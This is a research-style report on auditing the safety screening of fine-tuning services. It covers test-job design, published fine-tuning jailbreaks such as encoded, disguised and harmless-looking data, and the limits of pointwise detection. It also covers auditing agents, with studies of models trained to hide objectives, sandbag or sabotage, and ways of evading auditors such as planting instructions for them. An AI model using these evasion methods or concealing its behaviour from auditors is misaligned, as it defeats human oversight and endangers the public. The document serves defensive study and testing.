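| Qwen3.5 0.8B (Together AI) | $0.34 | $4.00 (minimum charge) | $240 | $1,200 |

Adding equal numbers of borderline and harmless datasets would triple these figures. Even so, a test with 300 datasets of each kind would cost $270 on GPT-4.1 mini. Writing 900 distinct datasets would probably cost far more than training on them.

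On Azure, submitting test jobs with prohibited data could be free, because Microsoft does not charge for a job if it blocks the data or the finished model. The tester would pay only for the prohibited jobs that Microsoft failed to block. Studying the resulting models would add an hourly hosting fee, which applies whether or not anyone uses the model, according to Microsoft's *manage costs* guide.

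Access is a bigger obstacle than price for most outsiders, because OpenAI no longer accepts new fine-tuning customers. Microsoft continued to offer fine-tuning of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini after OpenAI stopped, but only to customers who had started by March 31, 2026. A researcher without an older account would have to test other models.

### Why the bound does not cover attackers

The 1.0% bound applies only to datasets drawn from the same pool as the test datasets. Ordinary customers who break the rules carelessly may well submit data like that, but an attacker has good reason to submit different data.

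Suppose the service blocks all openly hateful datasets but never blocks a certain disguised kind. If the tester's pool contains none of the disguised kind, the service will block 300 of 300, and the bound will be 1.0%. An attacker who uses the disguised kind will still succeed every time, even if the tester increases the sample to 3,000 and lowers the bound to 0.1%.

Egler and colleagues point out that an adversary may use a dataset that looks completely innocuous, and that the resulting model may behave well until it receives a trigger that only the adversary knows. Levy and Perl exclude deliberate attacks from their certification method because it treats failures as random events, as aviation engineers do when they estimate how often a component will break.

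Adding some disguised data to the pool helps only if the tester reports its results separately. If 5% of the pool is disguised and the service misses all of it but catches everything else, the overall miss rate is only 5%, which hides a complete failure on one kind of data. But separate results need larger samples. A tester who divides 60 jobs among six kinds of data has ten of each, and even if the service catches all ten of one kind, the upper bound on its miss rate for that kind is 26%.

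If a service blocks every test job that contains plainly prohibited data, an outsider learns mainly that it stops careless misuse. The outsider learns more if some of these jobs get through, because a service that misses obvious violations is unlikely to catch subtle ones.

### Why false alarms matter just as much

A service that rejected every dataset would be useless, but it would get a perfect score on a test made only of prohibited data. The harmless datasets reveal this problem, and the same formula applies to them. If the service accepts all 60, the false positive rate is at most 4.9% with 95% confidence. If it wrongly rejects three of the 60, the best estimate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 14%.

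The harmless data needs to resemble what real customers upload. A service might accept 60 collections of recipes and still reject medical notes, crime novels or records of customer complaints. These last three kinds are harder for a filter to classify, so leaving them out of a test will make the false positive rate look too low.

Customers' complaints suggest what to test. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer ran a rejected file through OpenAI's public moderation tool, which scores text for harmful content, and no entry reached even a very low threshold of 0.001. In *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*, an Azure customer used OpenAI's tool to filter out some conversations and resubmitted the data, but Microsoft rejected it again. The data included dialogue from films and television.

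These cases may be false alarms, or the providers' screening may cover harms that the public tool does not. The customers may also have misjudged their own data. The film dialogue, for instance, may have contained a lot of violence. Testing datasets that independent reviewers have already labeled harmless would remove most of this doubt. It would also give a false-alarm rate, which can't be calculated from complaints because customers whose jobs succeed rarely post about them.

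### What messages and logs reveal

For each job, the tester should save the exact error message, the full event log with timestamps, and the base model version. Some error messages reveal more than others.

| What the customer sees | What it indicates | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Azure: the training data failed checks for named harm types | Dataset screening blocked the job | Which examples were at fault and how severe they were |
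| Azure: the model scores above acceptable thresholds for named harm types | Post-training evaluation blocked the model | The model's score and the threshold |
| OpenAI: the training file is unsafe | OpenAI objected to the file | Which examples were at fault and how many would have been acceptable |
| OpenAI: an internal error interrupted the moderation evaluation | The evaluation started but hit a technical fault | Whether the model would have passed |
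| Azure: a system error with code 500 | The job failed | Whether any safety check was involved |

Azure has one safety message for the data check and another for the model check. OpenAI's message about unsafe files combines two possible reasons: the file has "too many examples" that break the rules, or it tries to create a model whose answers would break them. "Too many" implies that OpenAI tolerates some violations, but the customer doesn't learn how many, and a file just over the limit gets the same message as a file full of abuse. A tester could estimate the limit by submitting many variations of a file, but the provider would have trouble telling this from an attack, and publishing the result would help real attackers.

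The times in an event log can help show which stage blocked a job. If the log records a finished model before the failure, the file had passed any screening that took place before training. Differences of a few seconds are harder to interpret. OpenAI took seven seconds to validate the files in the February 2026 log, but less than a second in the log from *refusals_v3 moderation eval failing on fine-tuning jobs again*. The file in the second log may have been smaller, or OpenAI may have already approved it for an earlier job.

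Technical faults are the easiest results to misread. In October 2025, customers in *Fine-tuning Safety Evaluation Error* received messages that mentioned "hate", "illicit" and "sexual". The messages reported that the evaluation had crashed while testing the named category, but they could be mistaken for safety verdicts. One customer's data was unrelated to any of these topics. A script that searched error messages for the names of harms would have counted the crashes as successful blocks.

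Azure's general system error is even less informative. In *fine tuning is failing with 500*, a moderator from Microsoft's external staff said the cause might be temporary instability, a lack of capacity or a problem with internal validation. If the same job succeeds on a second try, the moderator added, the problem was usually temporary. Resubmitting is also sensible for a tester, as long as the test plan sets the number of retries in advance.

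Providers' status pages can sometimes explain why a test job failed. A notice from OpenAI (2025) described a fault that September in the last step of new fine-tuning jobs, which would have been a good explanation for test jobs that stalled at that point. But the customer who reported the later refusals_v3 failures found nothing on the status page, even though three runs on two base models had failed in the same way. The absence of a notice is therefore weak evidence that the service was working normally.

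How the tester counts these faults can change the result considerably. Suppose that out of 60 prohibited datasets, the service blocks 54 for safety reasons and the other six jobs crash. Leaving out the crashes gives an upper bound of 5.4% on the miss rate. Counting all six as misses raises the bound to about 19%. A careful tester would resubmit the six jobs and, if they crashed again, publish both figures.

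### Testing the models that get through

If a prohibited dataset produces a usable model, the safeguard has missed it. The tester still needs to find out whether the training made the model less safe, usually by giving the fine-tuned model and its base model the same harmful requests and comparing how often each refuses.

The comparison should also include the model trained on the matching harmless data, because harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals too. Suppose the base model refuses 320 of 330 requests, the model trained on harmless data refuses 305, and the model trained on prohibited data refuses 250. About 15 of the lost refusals probably come from fine-tuning itself, and the other 55 from the prohibited content. Comparing only the base model with the last model would have attributed all 70 to the content. A large drop in the harmless model's refusals would also show that the provider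 had released a weakened model even though the training data contained nothing prohibited.

Small differences in test results may be noise. *Bounding the Black Box* cites research in which minor changes to the form of a request made leading models switch between refusing and complying 5–20% of the time. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examined 150 fine-tuned checkpoints and found that safety scores also varied with the random seed used in training and with the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. A tester should therefore train several models on each dataset with different seeds, keep the temperature and wording the same, and send every request to each model more than once.

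Some of the test requests should relate to what each model learned in training, since a standard set can miss the damage that training caused. Inference-time filters may block some answers, so the benchmark measures what a customer could get from the service, which may be less than the model would produce without filters. After testing, the tester should delete any model that no longer refuses harmful requests and tell the provider how the dataset passed its checks.

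### Repeating the test

A provider can change its checks at any time, so the results of even a well-designed test soon go out of date. In each round of testing, the tester should resubmit one fixed group of datasets and add a newly written group. If the verdicts on the fixed group change, the service has probably changed. The new group is needed because the provider may have learned to recognize the old files.

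A tester should recheck a changed verdict before publishing it. In the forum thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a dataset that had once passed began to fail. The reply treated the failure as a fault that OpenAI had fixed, and suggested waiting a day or two before retrying. A monthly test run during that period would have recorded the malfunction as a stricter safeguard. Rerunning the changed jobs a few days later would have exposed the mistake.

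Repeating the test also makes a misleading result more likely, a problem that Cen and Alur note for audits in general. Each 95% bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so over 12 independent monthly tests, the chance that at least one bound is too low can reach 46%. To keep the chance for the whole year at 5%, the tester can allow about 0.4% a month. Each monthly test then needs 107 prohibited datasets instead of 59 to show that the miss rate is below 5%. At the price of GPT-4.1 mini, that would cost about $32 a month.

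## What have published attacks shown about dataset screening?

Published attacks show how well a service stops people who are trying to get past its screening, while test jobs with plainly prohibited data show whether it stops careless customers. Between 2023 and 2025, researchers repeatedly used the fine-tuning services of OpenAI, Google and Amazon to produce models that complied with harmful requests. Screening now stops much openly harmful data, but there is little sign that any provider has stopped attacks whose training data looks harmless.

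A successful attack is evidence about more than the screening, because the finished model also had to pass any tests the provider ran before releasing it. The attack therefore shows that the combined checks were not enough to stop it, but it does not always show which check failed.

### The record since 2023

When OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning in August 2023, it announced in *GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning and API updates* that training data would pass through its Moderation API and a second system powered by GPT-4. Two months later, Qi and colleagues reported that ten openly harmful examples were enough to remove the model's refusals. Either the screening missed those examples or OpenAI allowed a small number of harmful examples, as its later error message about "too many examples" implies.

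In 2024, Danny Halawi and colleagues showed that encoded text could carry harmful content past the usual filters. That October, the research organization FAR.AI reported in *GPT-4o Guardrails Gone* that a new attack got GPT-4o to answer virtually any harmful question.

Two attacks on OpenAI's service followed in early 2025. Researchers at the software company ServiceNow used only harmless training data to produce a version of GPT-4o that complied with up to 57% of a standard set of harmful requests. Dvijotham, Kazdan and Puri put the cost at under $100 in *Using harmless data to bypass AI alignment*. In *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute trained GPT-4o to answer harmful multiple-choice questions, using examples that each looked harmless on their own.

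*Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, FAR.AI, July 2025) reports the broadest test, with attacks on five OpenAI models, three of Google's Gemini models on Vertex AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku on Amazon Bedrock. The researchers scored each model's answers to 60 harmful requests from 0 (useless to a criminal) to 1 (as useful as possible), and their strongest attack consistently scored close to 1. Each fine-tuning job cost $50 on average and took between 1.5 and 4 hours.

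Murphy and colleagues also checked whether the attack made the models less capable, since a model that complies with every request but answers poorly is less dangerous. Three of the four OpenAI models they tested for this did about as well on a general knowledge test as before, while GPT-4.1 mini did noticeably worse. In several cases newer models were more vulnerable than older ones, so an outsider can't assume that a provider's latest model is its best protected.

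### Did the early attacks stop working?

Murphy and colleagues wrote that earlier attacks were blocked by modern moderation, removed only some of a model's safeguards, or made its answers worse. Only the first of these shortcomings can be credited to screening.

The attacks that screening did stop mostly used openly harmful data. *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026) reviews the earlier research and concludes that widely used moderation systems readily detect such data. It contrasts these attacks with later ones that hid the harmful content or did without it altogether. Later tests on OpenAI's service fit this account:

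| Earlier attack | Who tested it or something similar later | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues (2023), openly harmful data | Murphy and colleagues | Screening limited how much openly harmful data could get through |
| Qi and colleagues (2023), no openly harmful data | Egler and colleagues | Still worked |
| Halawi and colleagues (2024), encoded data | Davies and colleagues | Screening flagged some of the data for one version, but both versions produced working models |
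| Halawi and colleagues (2024), encoded data | Egler and colleagues | Both versions still worked |
| ServiceNow (2025), harmless data | Egler and colleagues | Still worked |

The third row is the clearest example of screening catching a disguised attack. OpenAI's system flagged encoded questions about explosives, and Davies and colleagues suspected that some telltale words had remained visible. They dropped those questions and trained the model on questions about copyright violation instead. The model still answered 90% of a separate set of explosives questions correctly.

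All eight attacks that Egler and colleagues reproduced succeeded, but they included only attacks they had confirmed would work, because they needed working attacks to test their auditing agent. Any attack that OpenAI had blocked would not have appeared in the study. Their results therefore show that at least eight attacks worked in 2025, but not what share of all published attacks did. They also left out the attacks from the AI Security Institute and FAR.AI, so the study provides no evidence on whether OpenAI later stopped either of those.

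### Does Google screen training data on Vertex AI?

According to Murphy and colleagues, OpenAI and Bedrock screened training data in 2025 but Vertex AI did not. The team trained Gemini models on Vertex AI using only harmful examples, which is good evidence that it did no screening. Bedrock flagged a collection of book passages that the team had used on OpenAI's service, which suggests that those two services screened data differently.

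In the same month, the Future of Life Institute stated in its index that fine-tuning Gemini 2.0 Flash on Vertex AI had safety mitigations. FAR.AI had attacked this model, among others. The institute repeated the statement in the index's late 2025 edition.

The two statements could both be true if "mitigations" means filters on prompts and answers rather than screening of the data. But the institute's link leads to settings for the Gemini API, and Murphy and colleagues warned that the Gemini API's safety behavior differs substantially from Vertex AI's. FAR.AI's result is better evidence about Vertex AI because it comes from jobs run on that service.

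The finding is less certain to still hold in December 2026, because FAR.AI tested Gemini 1.5 and 2.0 models and Google has since added newer ones. Google's current instructions for supervised fine-tuning don't mention safety screening of the data, which fits the 2025 finding but does not confirm it. A small test job with clearly prohibited data, submitted with Google's permission, could help settle the question.

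### The limit on pointwise detection

Most of these attacks show that one system failed on one date. The AI Security Institute's result is more general because it comes with an argument about every system that judges examples one at a time.

Suppose a provider rejects any dataset in which its screening flags more than a set number of examples. If each of an attacker's examples looks just like one from an honest customer, the attacker's dataset will receive about as many flags as an honest dataset of the same size, so no threshold can separate the two. A threshold that wrongly rejects 1% of harmless datasets would catch only about 1% of these attacks, and a stricter one would raise both rates about equally. A more accurate classifier wouldn't help either, because no single example contains anything for it to find.

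The same reasoning applies to inference-time filters that judge each conversation separately. Davies and colleagues built two monitors, one to detect violations of OpenAI's rules and one to detect anything suspicious. With both running, the monitors or the model's own refusals blocked 66% to 77% of the answers produced by the 2024 encoded attacks. The better of the institute's two new attacks was almost unaffected. GPT-4o still correctly answered 97% of 61 questions about explosives and all 39 about copyright violation; guessing would have scored about 25%.

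The other new attack scored somewhat lower, at 82% and 87%, because the suspicion monitor blocked some of its answers. Davies and colleagues attributed this to the monitor misapplying its instructions, since the answers were harmless in form. But a provider willing to block more honest customers could presumably have caught some of these conversations too. The theoretical limit applies fully only when the attacker's examples are indistinguishable from honest ones, and these were not quite indistinguishable.

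Banning any training data that contains harmful text, even inside a legitimate request such as a translation, would have weakened the institute's attacks in some cases but not stopped them. The institute tested versions of its attacks that would comply with such a ban, and these scored between 69% and 98% before any monitoring.

The experiments covered only multiple-choice questions. An answer that picks one of four options carries log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information, far less than a page of instructions, and the person asking has to supply the options. Getting detailed help this way might take a very large number of questions, which would make the activity easier to detect through account monitoring. Davies and colleagues outlined an extension to free-form answers, but they did not consider their attack the most practical one available.

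### What the limit leaves open

Davies and colleagues designed their attacks only to evade checks that examine each item separately and keep no information from one to the next. They encourage researchers to test other defenses that might work, including comparing many examples at once, running the provider's own tests on the finished model, and reading the model's internal activations.

Some descriptions of the result have gone beyond this scope. An early summary on the institute's website called current defenses against the misuse of fine-tuning "ineffective", without mentioning pointwise detection. When the paper appeared at the NeurIPS conference, it had a narrower title that matches the evidence better, *Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs* (2025). That version's abstract recommends more research on defenses that consider several data points together.

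Checks on a whole dataset can work in principle, because they can look for a pattern that no single example contains. They are also harder to run, because datasets can be very large and a search across thousands of examples will find many innocent patterns. The institute showed that an attacker could make its own pattern more varied with little loss of accuracy, which should make the pattern harder to find. But it did not run a detector against the varied version, so the experiment did not measure how much harder.

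Some evidence suggests that the alternatives help. Egler and colleagues' auditing agent, which examines the dataset and the fine-tuned model together, caught more than half of a set of attacks that basic moderation of the data missed. *CANARY* (2026) describes a check on the fine-tuned model itself that can detect much smaller amounts of harmful training data than classifiers that read only the model's answers, but its experiments used synthetic medical advice rather than real customers' jobs. Neither study tested its method on the institute's attacks.

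If a provider relies only on pointwise checks, its claim to stop all attacks is false, even if every test job so far has failed. If it also checks whole datasets, finished models or accounts, the institute's argument doesn't establish whether the claim is true, and an outsider needs evidence of how well those checks work.

### How did providers respond?

ServiceNow's case has the clearest disclosure timeline. The researchers told OpenAI about the weakness on January 17, 2025, and filed a formal security report six days later. On February 21, OpenAI acknowledged the problem and paid them a bounty. Its fine-tuning team confirmed it understood the attack and gave permission to publish. Dvijotham and colleagues do not mention a fix.

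Egler and colleagues later reproduced this attack on OpenAI's service, and it still worked. They almost certainly did so after OpenAI paid the bounty, since they worked from the published research. The best available outside evidence therefore suggests that OpenAI accepted the report, paid for it, and left the weakness in place for at least some time. The bounty confirms only that the weakness was real. OpenAI may have had reasons for leaving it in place. A quick fix might have blocked too many legitimate jobs, or the company may have relied on account monitoring that the researchers could not see.

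OpenAI and Microsoft added or documented further checks during these years. Davies and colleagues cite a 2024 Microsoft preview that included safety evaluation of fine-tuned models, and Egler and colleagues cite a section on safety checks in OpenAI's guide, which they read in September 2025. Neither citation links a new check to a particular attack, though published attacks plausibly encouraged this work. OpenAI gave no safety reason in its notice that it was closing its fine-tuning platform, so an outsider cannot treat that decision as a response to the attacks either.

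None of these cases involves an outsider rerunning an attack on a fine-tuning service after an announced fix and finding that the fix worked. FAR.AI did something similar for a different problem. It found that many leading models would try to persuade people of harmful ideas, such as incitement to violence, and disclosed the results to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, later models from all three companies made such attempts far less often, with drops of more than 50 percentage points in some cases. The models may have improved for unrelated reasons, but the people who found the problem could measure the change themselves.

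Confirming a fix to dataset screening would take more work, because each measurement requires a new fine-tuning job. The tester would need to run three kinds of job:

- **The original attack,** to see whether the provider now blocks it.
- **Close variations,** to see whether the fix covers the weakness or only recognizes the published data.
- **Harmless datasets with a similar format,** to see whether the provider has simply started to reject everything that resembles the attack.

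If the provider blocked only the first kind, it would have stopped people who copied the published data but few others.

### Why a fix says little about the next attack

Experts can develop a new attack in a day. FAR.AI's researchers thought of their 2024 attack on GPT-4o in the morning, built it in the afternoon, and had it working by the evening. They did not need inside information or much money. A provider that takes weeks to study a report and update its screening would struggle to keep up with attackers who work that fast.

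An attacker can also try several methods and needs only one to succeed. Suppose a provider has improved its safeguards enough that any new method has only a 20% chance of working. Someone who tries ten independent methods still has a 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89% chance that at least one works, unless the provider stops them through account monitoring. The ten attempts would cost about $500 at FAR.AI's average price.

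Defenses also tend to be specific to the attacks their designers had in mind. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, for instance, presents a detector for encoded attacks but does not test it on the AI Security Institute's kind of attack. In *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026), an open moderation model flagged 87 of 100 overtly harmful examples but only 7 of 100 that the researchers had reworked. In *One Step to the Side* (2026), Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues argue more generally that defenses against malicious fine-tuning fail once attackers adapt to them.

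Published attacks cannot show how often a new attack would succeed, because researchers rarely publish attacks that fail. If five teams succeed and publish while another 50 fail and don't, the success rate is 9%, but the published work shows five successes out of five. Providers could help by publishing how many outside attempts they have authorized and how many failed.

### When a published attack stops being evidence

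A successful attack permanently disproves the claim that a provider's checks had stopped every attack up to that date. But it becomes weaker evidence about the current service as the provider changes its screening and replaces its models. Murphy and colleagues noted that much of the earlier research had tested systems whose protections no longer matched the ones in use.

The OpenAI part of the experiment will also become impossible to repeat through the company's public service. OpenAI shut down fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 in October 2026, and its remaining customers will be unable to start new fine-tuning jobs from January 6, 2027.

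Once an attack is public, the provider can add the exact data to its screening. A later tester who finds the attack blocked will not know whether the provider fixed the underlying weakness. A report of an attack is therefore most useful if it gives the date, the service, the base model and the result of any later retest. The researchers can also keep a few variations unpublished for the retest and share them only with an auditor.

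The argument about pointwise detection will not go out of date in this way, because it applies to any service that judges each example by itself, whatever the version of its checks and whichever model the customer is training. To know whether it applies to a particular service, an outsider has to know how the provider's checks work, which a rejected test job rarely reveals.

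## How much more can an auditor detect with deeper access?

A rejected test job shows little about a provider's checks, so an auditor has good reason to ask for more access than a customer gets. Experiments suggest that the kind of access matters more than the amount. In the most relevant study, an auditor that could read the training data caught far more adversarial fine-tunes than one that could only query the finished model. Results from access to weights and activations are more mixed.

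### An auditing agent for fine-tuning jobs

In that study, Egler and colleagues built their risk-scoring auditor on Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from Anthropic, and gave it a set of tools. The agent could use the tools in any order and stop when it had enough evidence. The full set let it:

- read the training data, one example at a time
- get a summary of the whole dataset from a smaller model, which picks out suspicious examples
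- send the same question to the base model and the fine-tuned model and compare the answers
- run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests, adapted to match what the model had learned in training
- run computer code, mostly to encode and decode text

None of these tools exposes a model's weights or activations. The agent has black-box access to two models and outside-the-box access to one dataset.

The researchers tested the agent on the eight attacks they had reproduced on OpenAI's service, including ones that used encoded data, hidden triggers, or a small amount of bad data mixed into a harmless dataset. They also tested it on five harmless models, some of which were difficult cases, such as one trained on texts in Kashmiri and another trained on lessons that used insecure code as an example.

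The agent audited each model 20 times with each of nine sets of tools, which gave 160 audits of adversarial models and 100 of harmless ones per set. The table shows the detection rate at three false positive rates.

| Tools | 0% false positives | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question the models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Standard benchmark | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Read the data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
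| Read the data, question the models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| The same two, plus the standard benchmark | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| The same two, plus the adapted benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The same two, plus the summary | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% |
| The same two, plus the adapted benchmark and the summary | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

### Why it helps to read the data

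An agent that could only question the models caught almost none of the damaged ones at a 1% false positive rate, because it had to guess what was wrong with them. Many complied only when a request was disguised to resemble their training data, and there are too many possible disguises to find the right one by guessing.

Access to the dataset narrows the auditor's search. In one audit, the agent read three encoded examples, worked out the code, and used it to send a harmful question to the base and fine-tuned models. The base model could not understand the question, but the fine-tuned model answered it. In other audits, the agent found a suspicious instruction or trigger phrase in the data and confirmed that using it made the model stop refusing. These tests usually gave stronger evidence than the data alone, since a strange dataset may have an innocent explanation.

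An agent that reads training data one example at a time can easily miss the bad examples when they make up only 1% of the dataset. The summary tool helped the agent find them. OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged some examples in that dataset, but none of the bad ones. The agent had the most trouble with an attack whose training data consisted of number sequences with no apparent purpose.

The post-training evaluations that providers describe are similar to a standard set of harmful requests, which succeeded in about one in five adversarial audits here. A provider already holds every customer's dataset, so it could adapt its tests to each job without more access.

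### Why more tools did not always help

In the table, the agent with four tools caught 4.2% of adversarial audits at a 1% false positive rate. When the researchers also let it run code, this rose to 56.2%. Running code is useful for decoding text, but it is unlikely to explain such a large increase.

The two sets of tools seem about equally good by another measure, the AUROC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen adversarial case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1. Both sets had an AUROC of 0.811. The agent that read the data, questioned the models and ran the adapted benchmark had the highest, at 0.865.

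The jump probably came from a few audits of harmless models. At a 1% false positive rate, only one of the 100 harmless audits can reach the threshold. If several get the top score, no threshold separates them from the attacks, and the detection rate falls sharply. The 56.2% figure therefore depends partly on chance results in a few harmless audits. The set with the highest AUROC is a safer guide, because its detection rate stayed between 45% and 58% at all three false positive rates.

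Extra tools can cause false alarms by helping the agent find real weaknesses in harmless models. The Kashmiri model sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers were not very useful. Egler and colleagues acknowledge that a strong enough auditor can get a harmless model to misbehave. Some of these alarms therefore identified a real problem with the model, even though the customer had no harmful intent. A provider would count them as mistakes if it wants to catch attackers, but as successes if it wants to stop unsafe models. Any provider that publishes a false positive rate needs to state how it defined a false positive.

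Agents can also use good tools badly. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested a different agent on 56 models with hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or favoring one country's interests. Tools that produced useful clues often failed to improve the agent's results. The agent ignored some tools, followed misleading results from others, or drew the wrong conclusion from the right clue. It never tried one of the tools in two-thirds of the runs that offered it.

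Pooling several audits may be a better use of money than adding tools. Egler and colleagues ran ten audits of the same job and gave the reports to another agent, which investigated further before deciding on a score. When the agents could only read the data and question the models, pooling raised the detection rate at zero false positives from 5.6% to 49.4%.

### What a flag would mean in practice

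Suppose one fine-tuning job in 1,000 is adversarial, and a provider uses the agent with all its tools at a 1% false positive rate. The chance that a flagged job is adversarial is

P(adversarial | flag) = (0.001 × 0.562) / (0.001 × 0.562 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.053

Out of 100,000 jobs, the agent would flag 56 of the 100 adversarial ones and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so about 5% of its flags would be correct. If the agent could only question the models, 0.14% of its flags would be correct, barely better than the 0.1% expected from picking jobs at random.

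A flag that is usually wrong can still be useful, because it would cut the number of jobs that need a closer look from 100,000 to about 1,055. But a provider could not reasonably block every flagged job, so the share of attacks it stops would also depend on its reviewers. If tired reviewers dismissed half of the flagged attacks along with the false alarms, a provider that detects 56% of attacks would stop only 28%.

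A second check with the same error rates would raise the share of flags that are correct to about 76%, if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. Running the agent again would not achieve this, because whatever made a harmless dataset look suspicious the first time would still be there.

The 5% figure is very uncertain because it rests on one false alarm in 100 audits. The 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate runs from 0.03% to 5.4%. A flag would be right about 70% of the time at the low end of that range and 1% of the time at the high end.

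Even this range is too narrow, because it treats the 100 audits as independent when they covered only five models. None of the five harmless models set off the alarm repeatedly at this threshold, but if they were a random sample, up to 45% of harmless datasets could still do so, by the formula used earlier for test jobs. The researchers also calculated the error rates on the same audits they used to set the threshold, which tends to make a detector look more accurate than it is. However, they chose some harmless datasets for their difficulty, so ordinary jobs might cause fewer false alarms.

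The detection rate is an average over eight attacks. The agent caught some of them much more often than others, and a real attacker would choose one that it tends to miss. The researchers tried to distract the agent with irrelevant data and failed, but they warn that a more skilled attacker might succeed. An attacker could also plant instructions in the dataset for the agent to report the job as harmless.

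Cost could limit how widely a provider uses such an agent. An audit with the simpler tools cost about $1, less than 1% of the $120 the researchers spent on an average fine-tuning job. But the small test job on GPT-4.1 mini described earlier costs $0.30. For jobs of that size, an audit would cost several times as much as the training, and pooling ten audits would multiply that cost by at least ten. A provider might be tempted to skip auditing small jobs, but a cheap attack would use jobs of that size.

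### Could an outsider run the agent?

Egler and colleagues designed the agent for providers, but they released the code. A customer has most of what the agent needs to audit the customer's own jobs, including the dataset and the ability to send questions to both the base model and the fine-tuned model.

An outsider could therefore run the agent on any test job that passed the provider's checks. If the agent found clear evidence of harm, the provider would have released a model that a $1 audit could catch. Finding nothing would tell the outsider little, since the agent misses many attacks. The result would show only how well the provider's checks performed, not whether the provider uses a similar agent.

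The researchers wrote their code for OpenAI's service, so an outsider would have to adapt it for any other. The outsider would also need a capable auditing model that won't refuse to work with harmful material. Egler and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 because the safeguards on a stronger model, Claude Opus 4, made it refuse part of the work. With two of the tools, OpenAI's o3 caught 16.6% of adversarial audits at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 20.3% for Sonnet 4. Qwen 2.5 72B, an open model, raised fewer false alarms but was much worse at getting the damaged models to behave in ways that showed the damage.

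Auditing other customers' jobs would be much harder, because the provider would have to share each customer's dataset and let the outsider query each customer's model.

### Do weights and activations help?

Auditing games offer some evidence. One team deliberately trains a flaw into a model, and other teams try to find it without knowing what it is. In a game that Samuel Marks and colleagues organized in 2025, the flaw was that the model aimed to exploit errors in how its answers were scored during training. Three of the four teams found it, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the successful approach relied on access to the model's weights and training data, while the team limited to the ordinary programming interface failed.

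This result is suggestive, but only one team had limited access. If access made no difference and one team was going to fail for some other reason, there was a 25% chance it would be that team. The game also can't show how much the weights helped and how much the data did, because every team that had one also had the other.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an AI agent that played the same game. The agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts, or 42% when another agent combined the findings of many runs. Tools for searching the training data and for interpreting the model's activations were both key to its success. Anthropic had used this game to develop the agent as well as to test it, so the success rates may be too high.

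In AuditBench, the agent had no access to the training data, so it is easier to see how much access to activations helped, which was less than one might expect. With an ordinary chat interface, the agent identified the hidden behavior 35.5% of the time. Tools that read or changed activations raised its average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit. On models trained more strongly to conceal their behavior, the same tools made the agent slightly worse.

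The best tools in AuditBench used only the model's inputs and outputs, and raised the success rate to between 52% and 58%. They let the agent write the beginning of the model's answer, have the model write the user's side of a conversation, or have it continue plain text outside the chat format. A second model supplied varied prompts for each method. An outsider who cannot get a model's weights might gain a lot by asking for these ways to query it. Providers would probably accept that request more readily than a request for weights, although such inputs could also help attackers get around refusals.

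*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for comparisons between two models. A language model that compared the two models' answers found differences in behavior about as well as an activation-based method.

One study points clearly the other way. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning, using web text unrelated to the training. For each of the first few positions *j* in a text, they calculated

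δⱼ = hⱼ(fine-tuned) − hⱼ(base)

where *h* is the list of activations halfway through the model. They averaged this difference over 10,000 texts, translated it into related words, and also added it to the fine-tuned model's activations to exaggerate what the model had learned. An agent with these results identified the general aim of the training for 91% of 33 models, without seeing the dataset. The best agent that could only question the models managed 39%.

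This method might catch some attacks that reading the data would miss. One of the 33 models had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences, the type of data that Egler and colleagues' agent had the most trouble with. The activations pointed directly to "cat". This is one harmless example, but it suggests that the two kinds of access could compensate for each other's weaknesses.

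The traces were easy to remove, however. When the researchers mixed the training data with an equal amount of unrelated text, the agents could no longer reliably identify even the general topic. Ordinary, varied fine-tuning also left few traces or none. An attacker could probably weaken this method by padding a dataset with harmless examples, though training would take longer and the attack might be less effective.

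### Concealment can defeat deeper access

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit that went badly even though the auditors had deep access. They had to work out which of five models were hiding their true abilities. Another team had trained two of the models to do this and given the harmless ones odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

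With 160 hours of work and access to the models' activations, the auditors classified one of the five models correctly and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. After another 80 hours, with permission to train the models further, they classified two correctly, which is slightly worse than tossing a coin. Detectors based on activations flagged one of the deceptive models, but the models' odd habits also triggered them, and the auditors did not know which signals to trust.

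Audits have gone much better when nobody was trying to deceive the auditor. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic report that a person working with an auditing agent identified three models that sabotaged the company's work and raised no false alarm about two harmless ones. The researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

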